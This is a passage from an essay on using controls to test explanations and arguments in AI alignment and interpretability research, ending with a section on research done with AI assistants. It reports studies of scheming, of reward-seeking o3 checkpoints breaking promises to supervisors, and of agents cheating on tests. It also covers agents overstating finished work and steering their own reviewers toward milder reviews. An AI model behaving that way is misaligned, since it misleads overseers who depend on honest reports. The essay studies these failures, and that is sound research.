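4. Estimate how long a competent person would need to reach the same result from scratch.
5. Only then give a probability that the claim is true.

The second task would probably have exposed the problem with the coherence theorems. The fourth comes from the questions Open Philanthropy asked its reviewers. Two reviewers gave very different answers about the same paper, so it helps to ask more than one person and treat the answers as rough.

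Before sending the text, authors should also write down the restatement they expect and the criticisms they think likely, as Soares did, so that they can't decide afterwards that they had foreseen everything. Someone else should judge whether the reader's restatement matches theirs. In Keysar and Henly's experiment, speakers overestimated their success but informed overhearers didn't, so a colleague who knows what the author meant, and didn't write the text, is probably a fairer judge.

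Dewey's 100 hours are more than most people will spend on a stranger's theory, so it makes sense to send one claim and the page or two that support it. If the reader restates the claim incorrectly, the author will be tempted to explain it in conversation, which may help that reader but leaves the text as unclear as before. The author should instead revise the text and give it to somebody new, because the first reader now knows what it was supposed to mean.

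## Trying the explanation on cases with known answers

An outside reader can restate an argument correctly and still be wrongly convinced by it, just as its author was. One way to check the argument is to apply it, or its method, to a case where we already know the answer. If an explanation would be just as satisfying where there is nothing to explain, the satisfaction is no evidence that the explanation is right. And if a parallel argument would prove something we know to be false, the original argument's persuasiveness is little evidence that it is right.

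A negative control is a case known to contain nothing to explain. Researchers can use one to estimate how often they find a wrong explanation convincing. They usually have to guess this rate, which largely determines how strongly their conviction counts as evidence. Nobody has measured it for theories of agency. Researchers have come closer in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, because anyone can build a network that has learned nothing.

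### Explanations of random networks

A common way to find out what a neuron in a language model does is to feed the model many sentences and read the ones that activate the neuron most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) was an early warning about this method. It studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. A neuron's top sentences seemed to share a clear meaning, but the same neuron's top sentences from a different dataset suggested another meaning. Anyone who looked at only one dataset would have a satisfying explanation and no reason to doubt it. Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the fact that each dataset covers only a small part of the range of possible sentences. They recommended using several datasets.

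Researchers later turned to sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of "features". There are many thousands of features, but only a few are active at a time. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of it, such as "names of rivers". To score the description, researchers take new passages and mark the words where the feature is supposedly active, correctly in some passages and incorrectly in others. A language model then judges which markings are correct, given only the description and the marked passages. A good score means the description predicts when the feature is active.

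Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights (adjustable numbers), and on altered versions of the same models, sampling 100 features from each autoencoder.

| Version of the model | What training contributed | How well descriptions predicted the features |
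|---|---|---|
| Normal | Everything | Well |
| All weights replaced with random numbers of similar size | Only the typical size of the weights | Often about as well as in the normal model |
| The same, but keeping the model's representations of single words | Those representations | Often about as well |
| The model before training started | Nothing | Often about as well |
| Normal, but with fresh random noise in place of every word | Everything, but the input was meaningless | About as well as guessing |

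The noise in the last row shows that the score can come out low, so the descriptions of random networks must have captured something, mostly individual words. A feature in a random network tends to respond to one word or a few, so a description such as "the word 'river'" is accurate, predicts the feature's activity and scores well, but it doesn't describe anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words, and found a difference that the popular score had missed. In the trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if the features were becoming more abstract, but it didn't grow in the random ones.

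Heap and colleagues don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. They found a wider gap between trained and random networks in their smallest models, which fits an earlier result in which the scores distinguished the two in very small models. Another group found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones.

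A defender of the method could add that the features in random networks are real. Many words and topics appear only occasionally in language, and a random network may preserve or even sharpen that pattern. Heap and colleagues think this is plausible and found some support for it in toy models. Because the random network had learned nothing, a good score can't show that a trained network has learned a concept. The score may still be evidence that a feature exists, since the random network did contain the structure of language and so was not a control for that claim.

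### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The mistake was to test many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each test gives a false positive 5% of the time, 1,000 tests will give about 50.

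*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the fish to name a general problem: a full analysis of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism still returns an explanation. In the paper's own example, the researchers gave a version of BERT with random weights 300 favourable and unfavourable sentences from film reviews, and looked for internal activity that correlated with the difference. Some correlations passed the usual 5% significance threshold. This was an easy case, because the researchers had deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests and didn't expect the correlations to survive it.

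They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's internal activity, and it detected favourable reviews better than chance. That result is harder to dismiss as a statistical error. A random network scrambles its input but doesn't erase it, so a probe can presumably still pick up traces of words such as "awful". Researchers can therefore wrongly conclude that the network has worked out the sentiment when the probe shows only that the information is present. Comparing each trained network with random versions removed some of these false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects substantially smaller.

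*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network a low bar. An explanation can pass that test and still be one of several incompatible explanations that fit equally well. Suppose a network has two separate routes to the same answer, and either is enough to produce it. A researcher who disables one route sees no change and may conclude that it does nothing, while a researcher who isolates the same route sees the right answer and may conclude that it does everything. More careful statistics won't settle this. The researchers need a different experiment, such as disabling both routes together.

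Some people object that an explanation should be judged by whether it is useful, with no need for a theory of when it is true. The paper replies that a test of usefulness can also produce dead salmon, meaning spurious findings, if nobody checks how a useless explanation would have scored. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses rather than test them. This exemption is sensible and matches Laudan's distinction between pursuing an idea and accepting it. But a conceptual researcher can't use it forever, because an idea stops being exploratory when other people start building on it.

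Controls can also be too strict. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues argued that a popular way of locating concepts inside networks, by swapping part of the activity from one input into another, can produce an illusion, because the swap may change the model's behaviour through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) showed that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the technical definition of an illusion, so the test could reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves considered sound. Wu and colleagues still thought the 2023 paper's examples had advanced the field. A test for illusions therefore needs to be tried on explanations that everyone agrees are good.

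### A dispute about whether networks are tangled

The same questions apply to a debate that began in October 2026. Years earlier, researchers had found a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many took such neurons as evidence of superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence, which had convinced "much of the field, including me". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. At least one of these explanations is wrong, but both have seemed clear to able people, and to Cammarata at different times.

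Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron responses in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Heap and colleagues found many one-word features in a random network, so to interpret that figure we would want to know what the same inspection finds there. The inspection does sometimes find that neurons are hard to interpret. The essay reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, while 99% to 100% were after changes to the network's design, with the same size and training data. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

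Meanwhile, some of the largest interpretability teams have changed their aims. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's team had tried to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. A complete account proved difficult, and over the previous year the team moved towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are largely practical. AI systems have done things that need investigating, including hacking attempts against real people, and newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

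These decisions don't prove that the earlier explanations were illusions, because a team can drop a sound line of research when something else becomes urgent. But the new work should be easier to check. If a monitor is supposed to notice when a model conceals a forbidden action, researchers can plant concealed actions, as AuditBench did with hidden behaviours, and count how many the monitor finds.

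### Whether users can predict the system they feel they understand

An AI system's actual outputs are also known answers, and researchers can compare them with what people think they understand. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Michael Chromik and colleagues asked people without technical training to work out how a model behaved in general from explanations of single decisions. The explanations came from SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a decision, such as how much an applicant's income and debts each affected the decision on a loan. Forty people took part in a supervised study and 107 in an online one. Their sense of understanding fell when the researchers examined it, much as it does when people have to explain how a zip works.

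A fall in ratings could partly reflect general modesty, as in the experiments by Meyers and colleagues. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal used a more direct test. They asked people to predict a model's outputs on new inputs, with and without explanations, and compared five kinds of explanation. In most cases they found no clear evidence that explanations helped, and people's ratings of an explanation didn't predict how much it helped them. A developer who chose an explanation method by asking users which one they liked could easily pick one that didn't help them predict the model's outputs.

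These results support Trout's preference for prediction over the feeling of insight, but predictions need controls too. Someone could correctly guess most of a loan model's decisions just by knowing that lenders prefer rich applicants. An explanation of the model deserves credit only for predictions that people couldn't make without it. The descriptions of features in random networks also made good predictions, but only about which words a feature responded to.

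### The counting argument for scheming

Controls work on arguments too. One of the clearest examples in alignment concerns scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned during training so that it can pursue other goals later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examined a counting argument for expecting scheming. To do well in training without scheming, a model must have a fairly specific goal, such as doing what its developers reward. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still have reason to behave well until training is over. Many more possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore do well in training, so other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

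In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that the same reasoning implies that neural networks should fail on examples outside their training data. To generalise to new examples, a network must compute something fairly specific. A network that has merely memorised its training data can do anything at all on new examples, so there are many more networks that memorise than networks that generalise. By this reasoning, other things being equal, training should produce a network that memorises.

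A small example shows how badly this prediction fails. Suppose a network is trained on 900 correctly labeled pictures of cats and dogs, then has to label 100 new ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label the new pictures, and all of them fit the training data equally well. If each were equally likely, the network would get about half right, and its chance of getting 90 or more right would be less than one in ten quadrillion. Real networks routinely do that well.

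The argument about memorising reaches a false conclusion, and it has the same form as the argument about scheming. That form therefore can't make the argument about scheming convincing, even to someone who is sure of its premises.

Carlsmith had already expressed doubts about the strict version and preferred a looser one. There seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some reason to think that training avoids them. Belrose and Pope replied that someone could have said the same about memorising. That is a fair reply, but we now have good reasons to think that training avoids memorisers. One is that we can test networks on new pictures. We have no similarly simple test for scheming, because a schemer would try to pass any test it recognised.

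#### Counting programs instead of behaviours

Hubinger answered that the objection is based on the number of possible behaviours, when it should be based on how many settings of a network's weights produce each one. There may be more ways to behave badly than well on new examples, but training chooses among settings of the weights, and many different settings can produce the same behaviour.

We can see the difference by treating networks as programs 1,000 bits long, though this is only a rough comparison. Suppose a rule that really distinguishes cats from dogs takes 300 bits. The other 700 bits can be anything, so 2⁷⁰⁰ programs contain the rule. A program that memorises 900 labels needs about 900 bits to store them, which leaves 100 bits for labelling the remaining pictures. There are only 2¹⁰⁰ memorising programs in total, one for each way of labelling those pictures, so programs with the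 real rule outnumber them by 2⁶⁰⁰ to one. This count correctly predicts that networks generalise.

Some evidence supports counting in this way for real networks. In 2023 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues guessed random weights for small networks until some fit a small set of training images. Those networks generalised about as well as normally trained ones, so weights that generalise seem to be common among the weights that fit.

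Counting programs doesn't restore the original argument for scheming, though. Suppose an honest model needs 50 bits to specify the goal its developers intended. A schemer can have any of 2³⁰ long-term goals, each taking 30 bits to specify. The number of possible goals multiplies the number of schemers by 2³⁰, but specifying any one goal divides it by 2³⁰, so the two effects cancel. That leaves the bits needed for the extra reasoning a schemer does, such as working out that it is in training and should play along.

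| Bits for the schemer's extra reasoning | Bits for the honest model's goal | Result of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | Schemers outnumber honest models by 1,024 to 1 |
| 50 | 50 | Equal numbers |
| 60 | 50 | Honest models outnumber schemers by 1,024 to 1 |

A difference of 20 bits is enough to reverse the answer, and nobody knows the real figures. A capable model probably already knows a lot about what its developers want, so it might need only a few bits to adopt that as its goal. A schemer may also need little extra reasoning if it can already think about its own situation. The dispute is now about how complicated each kind of model is and whether training favours simple models as strongly as this count does, and the observation that schemers could have many different goals is no longer relevant to it.

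Belrose and Pope went further and concluded that people should give very low probability, perhaps 0.1% or less, to scheming that arises by itself. They had other arguments, including doubts about whether networks have distinct goals in the way the counting argument assumes. The comparison with memorising can't support such a low figure alone. It removes a reason to expect scheming, so people who accept it should return to whatever they would have believed without the counting argument. Carlsmith, who put the probability of scheming at about 25% for sufficiently advanced systems trained by ordinary methods, had also relied on more than the counting argument.

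### Does a trained system aim at reward?

Many people have assumed that a system trained by reinforcement learning will want reward. The word "reward" makes this sound natural, but people also argue that because training selects for high reward, it will produce systems that aim for it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case that can be used to test this argument. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game, and it learned to run to the right through the level. It earned plenty of reward in training without aiming at the coin or at the number the training program computed. The argument applies to every system trained on reward, including this agent, and it gives the wrong answer here.

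Turner attacked the assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the program changes the network's weights θ after an action *a* in a situation *s* by

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave the action, ∇ is the direction in which to change the weights to raise that probability fastest, R is the reward, and α sets the step size. Reward only determines how strongly to reinforce what the network just did. The network doesn't have to receive R as an input or represent it. Turner concluded that systems trained this way won't come to value reward primarily and for its own sake.

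The qualification "intrinsically and primarily" matters because a system could pursue reward as a means to something else, just as a person can work for money. Turner also allowed that some systems might come to care about reward, but wanted people to explain how training would produce such a system instead of assuming it would. The essay was mainly about methods like the one above, not about systems designed from the start to search for the plan with the highest predicted reward.

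Turner's account of the mechanism is correct, but it fits two very different outcomes. Training strengthens whatever led to reward, which could be running to the right or working out which answers an automated grader will score highly. Someone who finds the mechanism illuminating could feel that it explains either result equally well, but we can't predict which one will occur from the mechanism alone.

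#### What Højmark and colleagues measured

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for a difference in behaviour between a model that does what its developers want and one that does what its grader rewards. The two usually behave the same, because developers try to reward what they want. So the researchers changed what the models believed by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed a model acting on it.

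They used checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training, from a single reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then needed that tool to finish its task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded task completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
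|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents hadn't taught it to lie. The belief that honesty would earn reward made it keep its promise nine times out of ten. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

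Højmark and colleagues ran a broader test using points of programming style that have no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They set four parties against each other in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. On average over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. Results for pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. Those pairs are a useful control, because if later checkpoints had only absorbed the documents better, we would expect the results for all the pairs to change.

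#### How they tested the measure itself

An earlier version of the measure gave models only one party's preference at a time. When Højmark and colleagues tried it on three models they had trained to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership), it couldn't tell them apart. A model trained to please the leadership, for example, read that European law favoured a certain style, reasoned that the leadership would approve of following the law, and adopted the style. Without these test models, the researchers might well have reported the earlier version's results as a discovery about o3.

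The final version, with opposed preferences, identified the right party in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four coding tests. Højmark and colleagues blamed the model, which had learned its role less well than the others, rather than the measure. They had some grounds, since training had at least moved the model towards users. But they gave this explanation after the control had failed, which makes it much less convincing.

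They had also adjusted the method many times to get reliable results, so its success on their own test models is weaker evidence than it seems. Two models trained by another organisation, Redwood Research, provided a more independent check. Both had learned to cheat on programming tasks by changing the tests. On one point of style, cheating raised the average difference in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, and from 2 to 15 in the other.

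#### What the result refutes

The experiment is good evidence against the unqualified claim that systems trained by reinforcement learning don't aim at reward. At least some checkpoints of o3 changed their behaviour a great deal depending on what they predicted would earn reward, and this tendency grew during training. Anyone who treated the title of Turner's essay as a general rule would have predicted otherwise.

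The findings of Højmark and colleagues don't contradict Turner's description of how reward works. Højmark and colleagues cite his essay for the point that a model can reliably earn reward without having any concept of it, and they call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it has that concept. Their findings also don't refute the narrower claim about intrinsic value, because their measure doesn't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and they don't know how far it applies to other models.

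A defender of the essay could say all this and be right. But if every future result of this kind is also compatible with "intrinsically and primarily", the claim rules out very little that anyone could observe. The defender could avoid this by saying now what a system that did value reward intrinsically would do differently, for example once it knew that no grader was watching or ever would be.

### Choosing a control before seeing the result

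People who choose a control after seeing whether their idea passes it can nearly always find one it passes, or a reason why a failure doesn't count. It is better to write down beforehand which control will be used, what result would count against the idea, and which claims the author will drop if that result occurs.

The case should lack the thing the idea is about but otherwise match the real one. Heap and colleagues kept their random weights about the same size as the trained ones, because otherwise any difference might have come from size alone. For an account of agency, a rock is a poor control because it differs from an agent in almost every way. A thermostat or a river flowing around obstacles to the sea is harder to exclude and therefore more informative.

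A test also needs a positive control, a case known to contain what the method is meant to detect. Unless the method has succeeded on such a case, finding nothing in a new model could mean either that there is nothing to find or that the method doesn't work. Højmark and colleagues say they would face this problem if their method found no reward-seeking in an unfamiliar model.

With automatic methods, the number of controls needed is easy to calculate. If a trained network scores higher than each of *B* random ones, the probability of that happening by luck is 1/(B + 1). With 20 random networks, this is 1/21, or just under 5%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that many such controls need no retraining and take very little compute.

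We can test human judgement in a similar way. The researcher who thought that a maze-solving network contained an optimiser could ask a colleague to write ten maze programs, five of which compare whole routes and five of which don't. The researcher sees only the paths the programs take and has to sort the programs into two groups of five. There are 252 ways to do this, so someone guessing would have a 1 in 252 chance of getting all ten right, but about a 10% chance of getting at least eight right. The researcher should therefore decide beforehand that eight isn't good enough. They may well fail, since a program that labels squares by distance can take exactly the same paths as one that compares routes. Failing would show them that their confidence couldn't have come from the network's behaviour.

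An author can test an argument in words by replacing its subject with a blank, as Belrose and Pope did: "There are more ways to be ___ than not, so training will produce something that is ___." The author then fills the blank with several properties for which the answer is known, preferably chosen by a critic. If the argument gives the wrong answer for memorising, for example, the author needs to find and openly state a premise that holds for scheming but not for memorising.

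A coin toss can help test a theory meant to explain observations. A colleague picks findings the author hasn't seen, such as whether larger models flatter users more than smaller ones, and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to report it correctly or in reverse. The author uses the theory to explain each reported result and rates how satisfying the explanation is before learning which version it was. After a dozen findings, the author can compare the average ratings for true and reversed results. If they are about the same, the theory's ability to make sense of real findings is no reason to believe it.

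## Judging ideas developed with AI assistants

A researcher can ask an AI assistant to do most of the checks described so far. Within an hour it will write out the explanation, define its terms, suggest controls and produce something like a referee's report. But if the assistant helped create the idea, its checks may miss the same problems it missed then.

Suppose a researcher wonders why some AI systems might resist correction by their developers, and has a vague feeling that their goals are "stiff". An AI assistant turns this into three smooth paragraphs and names the idea "value stiffness". It also adds a formula that equates stiffness with the curvature of the training loss, which is how sharply a model's error rises when its weights change slightly. When the researcher asks for a critical review, the assistant praises the central insight and recommends a longer discussion of related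 work.

The researcher now has fluent prose, a technical term, an equation, agreement and a favourable review. The experiments on jargon, equations and borrowed understanding suggest that several of these can each make a weak explanation more satisfying. Normally they would come from several people over several months, and one of those people might object. Here they all come from one system responding to one person's hopes, so together they provide little more evidence than a single opinion.

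### Why researchers trust AI tools

*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) sorts scientists' hopes for AI into four roles. An Oracle summarises the literature and suggests hypotheses, a Surrogate supplies data that would otherwise come from measurements or human participants, a Quant analyses data, and an Arbiter judges papers. In the invented case, the assistant is both Oracle and Arbiter for the same idea.

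Messeri, an anthropologist, and Crockett, a psychologist, expected scientists who trust AI tools to have three illusions. The first is the familiar illusion of explanatory depth. They cite studies in which people who searched the internet for explanations mistook access to information for their own knowledge, and students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated what they knew. Scientists may also have an illusion of exploratory breadth, believing that they are considering every testable hypothesis rather than only those that suit the tools. The third is an illusion of objectivity, in which they may believe that a tool has no standpoint when it reflects its training data and developers.

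In conceptual research, the illusion of breadth may be the hardest to notice. An assistant can offer ten definitions of agency in a minute, and a researcher who picks the best one may feel that they have surveyed the subject. If all ten treat agency as a property of a single system, the researcher can't tell from the list that agency could instead be a relation between a system and whoever is trying to predict it.

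Messeri and Crockett argue that better models won't get rid of these illusions, and that more convincing ones may make them worse, because the illusions come from how people trust AI. That seems right about whether users understand an idea, but less so about whether the idea is true. If assistants produce fewer wrong ideas, an idea that feels clear is more likely to be right, for the same reason as in the earlier calculation with Bayes' theorem. But users may still not understand the idea, and in that case they can't tell when the assistant is wrong. Messeri and Crockett expect less risk when researchers use AI for something they could do themselves, such as writing a routine program.

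### Felt and measured understanding

Their article makes an argument, drawing on experiments about other topics. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested AI-written explanations directly. They showed 128 people seven charts of the kind researchers use to explain an AI model's decisions, for example about credit or heart attack risk. Each person saw every chart twice, once by itself and once with an explanation written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The explanations raised average agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale. Trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01, and people who felt a larger gain in understanding tended to gain more trust.

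The study didn't measure whether anyone understood the charts better. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their findings fit two possibilities, that a logical-sounding text created an illusion of understanding or that it truly helped. People spent only about 5% longer on a page when it included an explanation, a difference that chance could have produced. Since they had more to read, they may have spent less time studying the chart.

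Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, measured both felt and actual understanding. They had 85 people, mostly students, discuss an academic concept with a chatbot for a few minutes, until they felt they understood it, and then graded their written answers. Users of an ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 but scored 1.90 out of 3, the lowest of the four groups. Another group, whose chatbot was based on research about learners who explain ideas to themselves, rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36.

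With both measures converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the ordinary users rated themselves at about 91 and scored 63, while the self-explanation group rated themselves at 83 and scored 79. Each group had only about 20 people, and the concept was one that others had already worked out. A version that gave hints and withheld the solution until the student had tried a step produced the largest learning gains.

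AI help doesn't always produce false clarity. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), programmers who used a coding agent understood their code less well than those who used a chatbot, but they also generally reported understanding it less. Across the study, people's ratings of their understanding rose with their scores. Their feeling of understanding was therefore some guide to how well they understood, though they may all have overrated themselves by a similar amount. Programmers may be better than philosophers at judging their own understanding because they regularly find out whether their code works.

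### Which explanations reduce false trust

A researcher also has to decide whether to believe what an assistant produces. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who couldn't easily check an AI model's answers themselves. They gave high school graduates eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an answer from a model. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. Five groups of 25 people saw different kinds of explanation.

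| What people saw besides the answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 47% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% | 44% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75% | 54% | 42% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 41% |

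Palod and colleagues define false trust as the figure in the last column. It was lowest when people saw arguments on both sides, and those people also accepted the fewest wrong answers. But the paper's claim that one-sided explanations increase false trust doesn't match this measure, which was highest when people saw no explanation. One-sided arguments did make people accept slightly more wrong answers, along with many more right ones.

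Two-sided arguments also weren't clearly better than the model's full reasoning at helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. In both groups, people accepted right answers about 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The two-sided format mainly made people more cautious, which is useful when accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake. With only about 100 wrong answers in each group, chance could easily produce the seven-point difference between the top and bottom rows of the third column.

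People judged the model's answers less accurately when they found its full reasoning helpful for understanding how it had reached them. They accepted 87% of those answers but judged only 56% correctly. When they found the reasoning unhelpful, they judged 67% correctly, partly because they became suspicious and most of those answers were wrong.

### The mistaken breakthroughs of 2025

In 2025, forum moderators and scientists began to hear from many people who believed they had made a major discovery with a chatbot. The LessWrong user eggsyntax wrote a guide for them, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025). It says that far more people had been fooled than had made real breakthroughs, but doesn't estimate how many believed they had made one.

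The guide lists several warning signs, including that the assistant confirmed the breakthrough in a long conversation or with its memory of the user switched on, and that the user hasn't published in the field. The theory often combines several fields, introduces new terminology and uses words such as "recursive", "emergent" and "coherence". Sometimes the assistant has told the user that their scepticism shows the idea is valid. The vocabulary is a weak sign in alignment research, where serious people use all three words, but confirmation in a long conversation is as much a warning sign for professionals as for anyone else.

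In the first of three recommended steps, the user gives a written summary to a different leading model, in a new account or with all memory off, and asks for a critical analysis. The suggested prompt doesn't reveal who wrote the work, because eggsyntax thinks models often offer validation when users present work as their own. The user also asks the model to consider several hypotheses about the project and give each a probability. Users should decide how much weight to give the answer before they see it. If it is critical, they shouldn't take it back to the first assistant, which may well persuade them that the criticism is mistaken.

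The second step is to state a specific hypothesis, publicly register its predictions, and run an experiment that could prove it false. The user should wait until after the experiment to write the shortest possible version of the idea and ask scientists for comments.

One commenter objected that scientists don't have to meet a fixed set of requirements. They can do valuable work without a hypothesis, for example by collecting observations or building equipment, and they can leave experiments to others. The commenter preferred to ask whether a person really knows the state of the art and has done the hard work that would make the idea useful to other scientists. eggsyntax mostly agreed, but worried that people who had been fooled would seize on any exception. Conceptual alignment researchers need the exception more often than most, since they usually can't carry out the second step. For them,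 answering the commenter's questions is better than simply skipping that step.

Another commenter doubted that anyone skilled enough for novel research could be fooled in this way, arguing that language models can't produce or verify novel ideas. eggsyntax considered this too strong and, in an addendum, also rejected some readers' mockery of any use of AI in science. An idea's validity depends on its content, whoever or whatever produced it. Later results support that reply. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents working on alignment failures such as deception had found a method that outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and remained effective on a model 4.5 times as large. AI involvement is therefore mainly a reason to give less weight to the author's confidence, the quality of the prose and the assistant's approval, and can't establish that an idea is wrong.

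### Specialists and work that is hard to check

Expertise helps, but specialists also report losing time to convincing mistakes. *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, a post from early 2025 by an alignment researcher, describes asking AI models for proofs that looked plausible but, on close analysis, had a step that assumed the conclusion. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled the author for a while, and the holes in proofs from OpenAI's o1, which the author tested next, took longer to find. A colleague predicted that later models would make errors too subtle for the author to detect. The author replied that one can ask for a computer-checkable version and count it as a failure if the model can't provide one. This is a good answer for proofs, and AI systems now regularly produce such versions, but nobody can write a computer-checkable version of a claim about what agency is.

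In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt described a similar problem in much longer projects. Work with AI agents on hard-to-check tasks often felt like good progress, but later turned out to have gone much less well. Agents skipped the trickier parts of a task, then produced long lists of what they had done, which implied that they had finished. When Greenblatt asked an agent directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically said at once that it hadn't. On conceptual and writing tasks, the models hardly seemed to try.

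Greenblatt also used separate copies of the model as reviewers. This helped, especially with an instruction not to trust existing descriptions of the work, but the reviewers had systematic weaknesses:

- write-ups sometimes convinced them that an agent had achieved something when it hadn't, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them to look for that exact kind of cheating;
- they missed much more cheating when nobody told them what kind to look for;
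- when agents launched their own reviewers, they sometimes gave them instructions that led to milder reviews;
- the reviewers' scores could be surprisingly unrelated to real progress, partly because agents that cheated got less done but looked better.

These are one person's observations, mostly of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Greenblatt deliberately used the models near the limit of their abilities. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that these particular problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would virtually disappear. But Greenblatt thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer may be about as hard as producing it, a description that fits conceptual research.

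Results from later in 2026 broadly fit this forecast. Clark reports a test in which an AI agent had to work out the properties of an unknown material using a simulator that was sometimes missing real physics. At their default settings, only the two most advanced models in the test, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, reliably coped with the missing physics. This is encouraging because the task rewards noticing that a convenient theory is wrong, but the task also has a known answer.

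The results were worse on more open questions. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises a study in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and the central questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The papers' original researchers scored the results at 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had misjudged what was worth publishing, backtracked poorly and responded unimaginatively when their research designs proved flawed. A repeat with a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, produced the same kinds of failure.

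### Misleading safety assessments without sabotage

Such mistakes could matter a great deal if AI developers rely on AI agents to do alignment research. People often worry that the agents might sabotage it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute, argues that the research could mislead its readers disastrously even if no agent tried to.

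Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps to study the next. The result is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the new system isn't pursuing a hidden objective. It would be unsafe to release the system to see whether it does serious harm, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or weaker models, and judge what the results imply. Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that have no clear criteria for success and whose results people judge in systematically flawed ways.

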